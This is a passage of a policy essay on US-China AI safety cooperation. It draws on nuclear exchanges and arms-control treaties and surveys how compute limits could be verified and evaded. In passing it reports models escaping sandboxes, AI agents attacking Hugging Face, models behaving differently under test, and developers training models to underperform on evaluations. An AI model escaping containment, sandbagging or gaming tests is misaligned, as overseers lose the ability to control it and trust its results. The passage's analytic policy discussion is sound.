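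In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues wrote that China seemed to rely on careful handling, rather than safe design, to prevent warhead accidents. They thought Russia might already have helped China with locks. If so, the American refusal kept little from China, and the United States missed a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons.

### The laboratory exchange of the 1990s

Early contacts between American and Chinese weapons scientists were informal, and the Americans learned a lot from them. Agnew took rock samples home from Lop Nur to help Los Alamos interpret the seismic signals from Chinese tests. Five more Americans toured the site in June 1990. Three of them had ties to US intelligence, and Hecker says the Chinese knew this.

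In February 1994, Chinese weapons officials and scientists visited the three main American weapons laboratories. They also asked to see the Nevada test site, but the Department of Energy refused. That October, Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the centre of Chinese weapons research. Their hosts spoke candidly about many subjects and proposed joint work on lasers, shock-wave physics and protecting nuclear materials. They were also interested in making weapons safer. That week, China tested an advanced warhead design at Lop Nur, and Hecker learned of the timing only later.

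The State Department approved an exchange in July 1994 but limited it to non-proliferation and safeguards, the methods for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised the scientists. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker objected to the limits. He had wanted to begin with basic science, which he thought was the best way to build trust, and move on to weapons safety later.

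Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The two sides shared methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear materials, monitoring facilities, controlling exports and verifying agreements. The largest event was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, where Chinese officials saw how to combine these tools into one system. The programme did not cover weapons design or weapons safety.

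The exchange ended because of an investigation that began with a different subject. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to examine whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead.

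The Cox Report, completed in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons. It also warned that Chinese scientists used visits and exchanges to draw information out of American colleagues. The US government then discouraged contact, and Beijing cut its ties with the laboratories.

Critics from Stanford University called some of the report's conclusions unwarranted. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that these secrets had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to weigh the benefits of scientific contacts before ending them.

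The formal programme cannot have been the source of the leak, because the informant's evidence surfaced in 1995, a year before the first workshop. The earlier, informal visits are harder to rule out. Hecker says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos, but he ran the laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and is defending his own record as well as the exchange.

An attempt to restart the exchange failed over the wording of a letter. China's General Qian Shaojun wanted Washington to state in writing that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The Bush administration could accept "legal", but after the Cox Report its officials would not call the exchange beneficial. Qian had personal reasons to insist, because many Chinese people had come to believe that their country's weapons scientists owed their success to theft.

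Cooperation continued with China's civilian nuclear institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. But strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats. Experts still met unofficially near Beijing in July 2026.

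One lesson of the argument over Qian's letter is that officials who approve an AI exchange should record what each side disclosed and gained, because they may have to defend the exchange years later to people who were not there.

### Joint testing today

For now, most joint testing takes place among allies. The British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in December 2024. The wider network of institutes, which does not include China, started with less sensitive tests, even though its members are friendly governments. Its pilot exercise that year used software from Britain and Singapore to test an open-weight American model for general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages.

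Some tools reach China without any agreement. For example, AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Help can also come from China. Xiao says an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Open-weight models also let one side test the other's work without permission. AISI and its US counterpart could examine Kimi K3 together because Moonshot had published it. Chinese institutes cannot examine the leading closed American models in this way, and the developers do not offer them in China. If an exchange covered only published models, Washington would therefore learn less about Chinese testing methods than Beijing would learn about American ones, and Beijing would have less access to the other side's models. Chinese experts such as Cai Cuihong, who insists on reciprocity, would probably object to the unequal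 access.

Bessent expects the new US-China dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models, but he has not said publicly which practices he means. At the Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan suggested tests for loss of control and for models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asked how to build sandboxes, or sealed test environments, that can contain these models, according to China Daily.

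Sandboxes would be a good place to start. Models in both countries have escaped from test environments, and a general account of how to close the gaps would do little to make a model more intelligent. But developers with a better sandbox may feel safe enough to train more dangerous hacking agents inside it. Engineers would also have to leave any weakness they had not yet fixed out of the account.

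Xiao proposes a technical working group that meets regularly to compare evaluation methods and expectations for testing before release. AI Safety in China reports that she has also suggested "joint or parallel scenario exercises". The parallel version fits the criteria better because neither country would have to give the other access to an unreleased model. Each would run the same exercise on its own models, with its own staff, and the two would then compare what they had learned about the method.

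RAND would begin with less technical subjects, where it thinks the United States could benefit from China's experience. All three of China's AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, so Chinese officials could say which reports had proved useful. Neither side would have to reveal secrets about its models, and the discussion would help the people designing the incident channel.

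## Agreed limits and how they could be checked

Agreed limits restrict what AI each country can build, unlike warning channels and shared safety methods. A government that keeps to a limit while its rival cheats may fall behind, so it will want some way to check that its rival is complying.

### How enemies checked nuclear limits

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. The agreement, usually called SALT I, came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, including some under construction. The Soviet Union still refused to admit inspectors, but missile silos are large concrete structures that take a long time to build, so American analysts could count them in satellite photographs. Each government promised not to interfere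 with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

The negotiators limited launchers because they could count them, although warheads do the damage. Both sides then added thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement by fitting several to each missile. A limit on AI chips could fail in the same way if developers learned to get much more capability from each chip.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, relied on inspectors as well as satellites, because satellites cannot show what is inside a factory or a missile canister. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors checked the declared sites and watched the destruction. Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice visits over 13 years, and the two sides made several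 hundred inspections in total. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk to check what left it.

Inspectors sometimes needed special equipment. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, so experts built a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

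The United States had demanded intrusive inspections for years, but it became less keen once Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them, because Soviet officers could then have visited American military plants too. American AI companies would probably react similarly to Chinese inspectors. The INF inspections ended in 2001. In 2019 the United States left the treaty, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which it said Russia had begun testing after the inspections ended.

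### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature a month before SALT I, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It provided for no inspections. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its own programme. It employed tens of thousands of people, some of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir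 Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

Inspectors might not have caught the violation either, since much of the equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Negotiators later spent years on a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose drug companies' secrets.

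Limits on large data centres would be easier to check than limits on trained models, because a large data centre is about as hard to hide as a missile silo, while a trained model is easier to copy and conceal than a culture of anthrax.

### China and nuclear limits

China has never agreed with the United States to cap its nuclear arsenal. When New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 4 February 2026, China's foreign ministry called the expiry regrettable and urged the United States to resume talks with Russia. It said China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", because its forces were not on the same level as those of the United States and Russia (The Straits Times' *Expiration of US-Russia arms treaty regrettable, says China*).

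The argument about scale is strong for warheads, since the United States and Russia hold more than 80% of the world's. It is weaker for launchers, since TAG24's *China says it won't join nuclear talks "at this stage"* gives an estimate of 550 Chinese strategic launchers, and New START allowed the United States and Russia 800 each. Some Chinese silos may be empty, but an inspector would have to look inside to find out. The need for such inspections is probably another reason for China's reluctance, because a smaller force depends more on its enemy not knowing exactly where the weapons are.

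Chinese and American officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023. China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension suggests that China might also break off talks on AI limits over an unrelated dispute.

China's position may have softened slightly in 2026. In October, the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported that Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning still called it unrealistic for the United States to demand that China join disarmament talks. A month later in Shenzhen, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat China's usual condition that the two larger powers make deep cuts first. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes the omission and quotes Trump as saying that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons. If he was right, China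 still had a condition, but negotiators could bargain over it.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, was unimpressed by the declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022, and that the five have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. He would start by freezing the size of all five arsenals.

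China does accept inspectors in other fields. International inspectors have visited its chemical plants since it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. That treaty applies the same ban to every member, whereas a nuclear deal would have to settle how many weapons each country could keep. Uniform rules might also suit China better in AI. But a common cap on new training would preserve the American lead, and China could ask the United States to make concessions first, as it has done over nuclear warheads.

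### The electricity a large training run needs

An agreement could limit what models are able to do, but the results would depend on the tests used, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. Most proposals limit computing power instead. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three common reasons: large training runs need buildings and a lot of power, governments can deny chips to a buyer, and the number of operations can be measured.

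Suppose two governments agreed that no developer could use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, used this figure as its reporting threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4×10¹⁴ operations a second in practice.

- One chip would need 10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10¹¹ seconds, or nearly 8,000 years.
- There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so a developer that wanted to finish in that time would need about 29,000 chips.
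- At 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would draw about 40 MW, roughly as much as 33,000 American homes.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, assume about 1 kW per chip, which would bring the total down to 29 MW. Either figure is well above the 10 MW at which they think satellites can reliably identify a data centre.

Large data centres can be identified by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 chips may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that would look unusual on an ordinary building of that size. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this single study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

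A satellite image can show a large site but not what its owner is doing there, so it is mainly a reason to send an inspector. Cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy, steady power, and a data centre that is used to train models now may later be used only to run them for customers.

A cheat could also train more slowly. Over a full year, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 8,000 chips and 11 MW of power, close to the level where satellite detection becomes unreliable.

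The choice of limit matters even more. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements that would ban training above different levels. The table shows the results of the same arithmetic for each of those levels and for the example.

| Most operations allowed | Draft agreement | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 4 MW |
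| 10²⁶ | None (the example) | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 290,000 | 400 MW |

A stricter limit leaves a wider safety margin but is harder to check from space. To address this, the strictest draft would require monitoring of every group of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. Governments would then have to track very small clusters, whereas SALT I required them only to count silos.

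### Why the visible part may shrink

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 40 MW to train today would take about 4.5 MW in two years at the slowest of these rates, and less than 1 MW within a year at the fastest.

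Governments could keep lowering the limit, or restrict the research that makes training cheaper. Restricting research is very intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that AI research seems harder to detect than activities states have tried to control in the past, because it takes relatively few chips. The checks it discusses include international search warrants and better lie detectors. But Barnett points out that few people can advance the frontier, so other countries might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project.

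A developer could also divide the 29,000 chips among 29 sites. Each site would draw 1.4 MW and could use the kind of chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Training across distant sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange a lot of data. Internet providers might notice the traffic, although Barnett thinks a competent adversary could disguise it.

The use of a model after training is the hardest part to monitor. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so a government that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove that it had destroyed every copy, even if it had. Some models also perform better when they run for longer, so a developer could stay below the training limit and make up part of the difference afterwards. For these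 reasons, Barnett wants governments to prevent dangerous models from being trained. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns for a halt to such training, but even someone who opposes a halt could accept his point about copying.

### The proposed checks

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to verify an AI agreement. The table groups the main ones.

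| Check | What it could detect | How a state could evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records, from factory to data centre | New chips that go missing | Smuggling, old stockpiles, undeclared factories | Factory inspections possible within a year |
| Cloud and power records | Large customers and heavy, steady power use | Splitting the work among providers or disguising it | Partly in use, but untested against determined cheats |
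| Devices inside chips | What a known chip is doing | Tampering, or a backdoor from the manufacturer | Years away |
| Devices attached to chips | Work that does not match what the owner declared | Tampering, or faked data | Research needed |
| On-site inspection | Missing, extra or misused chips at known sites | Hidden sites, or closed military ones | Simple versions possible now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, including some without a visible site | A small, loyal or frightened staff | Possible soon, but of uncertain value |

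**Chip records** look promising because few companies make the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates physical inspection of chip factories as highly feasible within a year.

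Records are less helpful for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but located the buildings housing only about 15%. They estimate that around a million chips would still be unaccounted for after more work on the rest. That is enough for more than 30 runs like the one in the example, though the missing chips are probably scattered among many owners.

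The records also depend on companies based in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. China is trying to build its own chip industry, partly because of American export controls. According to Reuters, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they worked on this, and that they were probably many years behind. If he is right, there is still time to set up a shared register. But the more China succeeds, the more the register will depend on Chinese chipmakers disclosing their own records.

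**Devices inside chips** could give the most precise evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software could interfere with them. Ansari describes stronger designs, including a separate processor in a sealed case that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features and another four years to get them into enough data centres. On that estimate, a project that started now would finish between about 2032 and 2034.

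China would also have to trust American chips that report on their owners, and its internet regulator has said it fears such chips. In July 2025 the regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any.

**Devices attached to chips** may be easier for rivals to accept, since both sides could examine them and some would fit existing machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes taps that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use. Inspectors could then rerun small parts of a declared training run on a separate, secure computer and check whether the results and the total power use matched the owner's account. Doctored code or data could still mislead them, and nobody has shown that the full method works against a determined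 state.

If all else fails, inspectors can have a data centre's power cut and check that it stays off. This method is crude, but it requires no trust in software. Governments would be reluctant to use it because it would also shut down any hospital or bank AI services running on the same chips. A state may also refuse to open a military data centre, and the other side could not tell whether it was hiding a breach or an ordinary military secret.

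**Whistleblower programmes** need no new technology. In the Soviet case, Pasechnik revealed what satellites had missed, but only after tens of thousands of people had kept the secret for well over a decade. Baker and colleagues accept that the value of such programmes depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who reported a breach to foreigners would take an enormous risk. American engineers have more legal protection, but could still be prosecuted for disclosing a secret government project.

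Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of checks, so that a state that cheated would have to defeat all of them. Their analysis covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months, and they say that states will probably be able to evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Their paper had not been peer reviewed when RAND released it. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about finding hidden data centres. They say that if a state is actively concealing its chips, nobody can rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 of them, which could be more than enough for the run in the example.

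Ansari suggests a more modest standard for these tools. A chip need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, much as a broken seal alerts nuclear inspectors. This is sensible as long as the other government is willing to act on ambiguous evidence, but few of the proposals explain what should happen after an inspector finds signs of tampering.

### Checking promises of human control

None of these checks would do much to verify what Biden and Xi said in Lima about nuclear weapons, or the broader military understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen. Both concern the human role in decisions, which has little to do with the number of chips, since the software that helps a commander choose targets may run on a few machines.

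If China let American inspectors read the software in its nuclear command system, they would first have to confirm that it was the version in use. Even then, after the inspectors left, an engineer could remove the step that requires human approval, perhaps by changing a few lines. Neither country is likely to allow such a visit anyway, because an enemy could learn from the software how to disrupt its command system.

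Inspecting the AI model itself would not prove compliance either. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, research into the inner workings of AI models does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept, whereas the neutron detector gave a physical measurement that experts on both sides could check. Even if the software required an officer's approval, the officer could still approve whatever it recommended.

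Indirect evidence is more realistic. Governments could publish their rules on who must approve a strike, brief each other on training, or invite observers to exercises. They could explain where their launch procedures require two people to act by hand. A state could fake any of this briefly, but it would find it harder to train thousands of officers in one procedure and secretly expect them to follow another.

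### Whether such promises are worth having

China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Nobody can verify that promise, and it has not reassured Washington much. But for decades China appears to have kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles, which was consistent with the promise. Such a norm can shape how a military trains and equips its forces, and outsiders can observe some of the results.

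A norm also gives other governments a standard to appeal to. In 2015 a group of UN experts that included Americans, Chinese and Russians agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace, including one against attacking other states' critical infrastructure. Such attacks have continued, but a victim can cite a rule that the attacker's government has endorsed. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* cites the cyber norms as evidence that rivals can agree when they all take part in the talks, but also that agreement may take ten years. The biological weapons ban helped in a similar way. The Soviet Union broke it, but had to do so in secret, and Yeltsin later found it easier to disown the programme because his country had promised not to have one.

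Critics would reply that the ban's main effect in the 1970s was to reassure the side that kept it. Other promises are worded so loosely that nobody could say whether a signatory had broken them. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government makes this complaint about the White House accord with AI companies. He objects that the words "believe" and "should" commit the companies to nothing anyone could test. The complaint applies equally to a promise that humans will be "involved" in major military operations.

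A false promise does more harm when the honest side gives up more by keeping its own. Keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons protects a state from its own machines' errors, whatever the other country does, so the Lima statement does little damage if one side is lying. In conventional war, however, an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. A commander who trusted an unverified promise could be caught unprepared, and one who distrusted it would have a reason to break his own government's promise first. This makes the broader Shenzhen understanding more dangerous to rely on than the narrower Lima statement, at least until the two governments define it.

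### The argument over a treaty

Several groups have drafted binding agreements. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose the strictest of the four in the table, which would ban large training runs, monitor data centres and limit research. The other three would also stop training above a fixed level. Lawyers and policy specialists have made less detailed proposals. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can limit how companies develop and release frontier models in ways that outsiders could verify and audit. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. She thinks it could work without trust if each side were confident enough that the other was also constrained.

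In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They asked for mandatory testing and for governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also asked the UN to consider a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could set standards and verify compliance. The signatories included leaders from Germany, Canada and Australia as well as the UAE and Kazakhstan, so support for outside checks is not limited to democracies. The United States and China did not sign, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. By late October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the idea of an international AI agency.

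Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that middle powers could act without the United States and China by admitting AI companies to their markets only after safety tests and independent audits (PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026)). This might influence companies that want to sell abroad. It would not affect military projects or models that developers keep for their own use, which are the cases where Washington and Beijing most need to check each other.

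The main obstacle is that neither the United States nor China has shown any wish for binding limits. Michael Kratsios again rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2026, and before his Washington summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". China speaks more warmly about global rules but has not offered to let inspectors into its data centres. James Andrew Lewis, the former negotiator who thinks AI is not ready for arms control, also seems right that the two sides lack an agreed account of the danger, whereas American and Soviet negotiators in 1972 at least agreed on what a missile was.

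Supporters answer that waiting could make a treaty impossible. Barnett classes a state's refusal to accept verification as reversible, because a new leader or a frightening accident could change it. He considers cheaper training methods and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Ansari argues that developing and installing the devices a treaty would most need may take as long as the chip industry stays concentrated enough to monitor.

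These arguments support preparing to verify a treaty more than they support signing one now. The two governments could fund research into monitoring devices, or test them in a few civilian data centres, without accepting any limit. They could also exchange lists of their data centres above 10 MW, much as the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of missile sites under the INF Treaty. Satellites can already find most of these data centres, so the lists would reveal fairly little unless they included the number and type of chips. China would probably leave out those details, because American officials could use them to tighten export controls.
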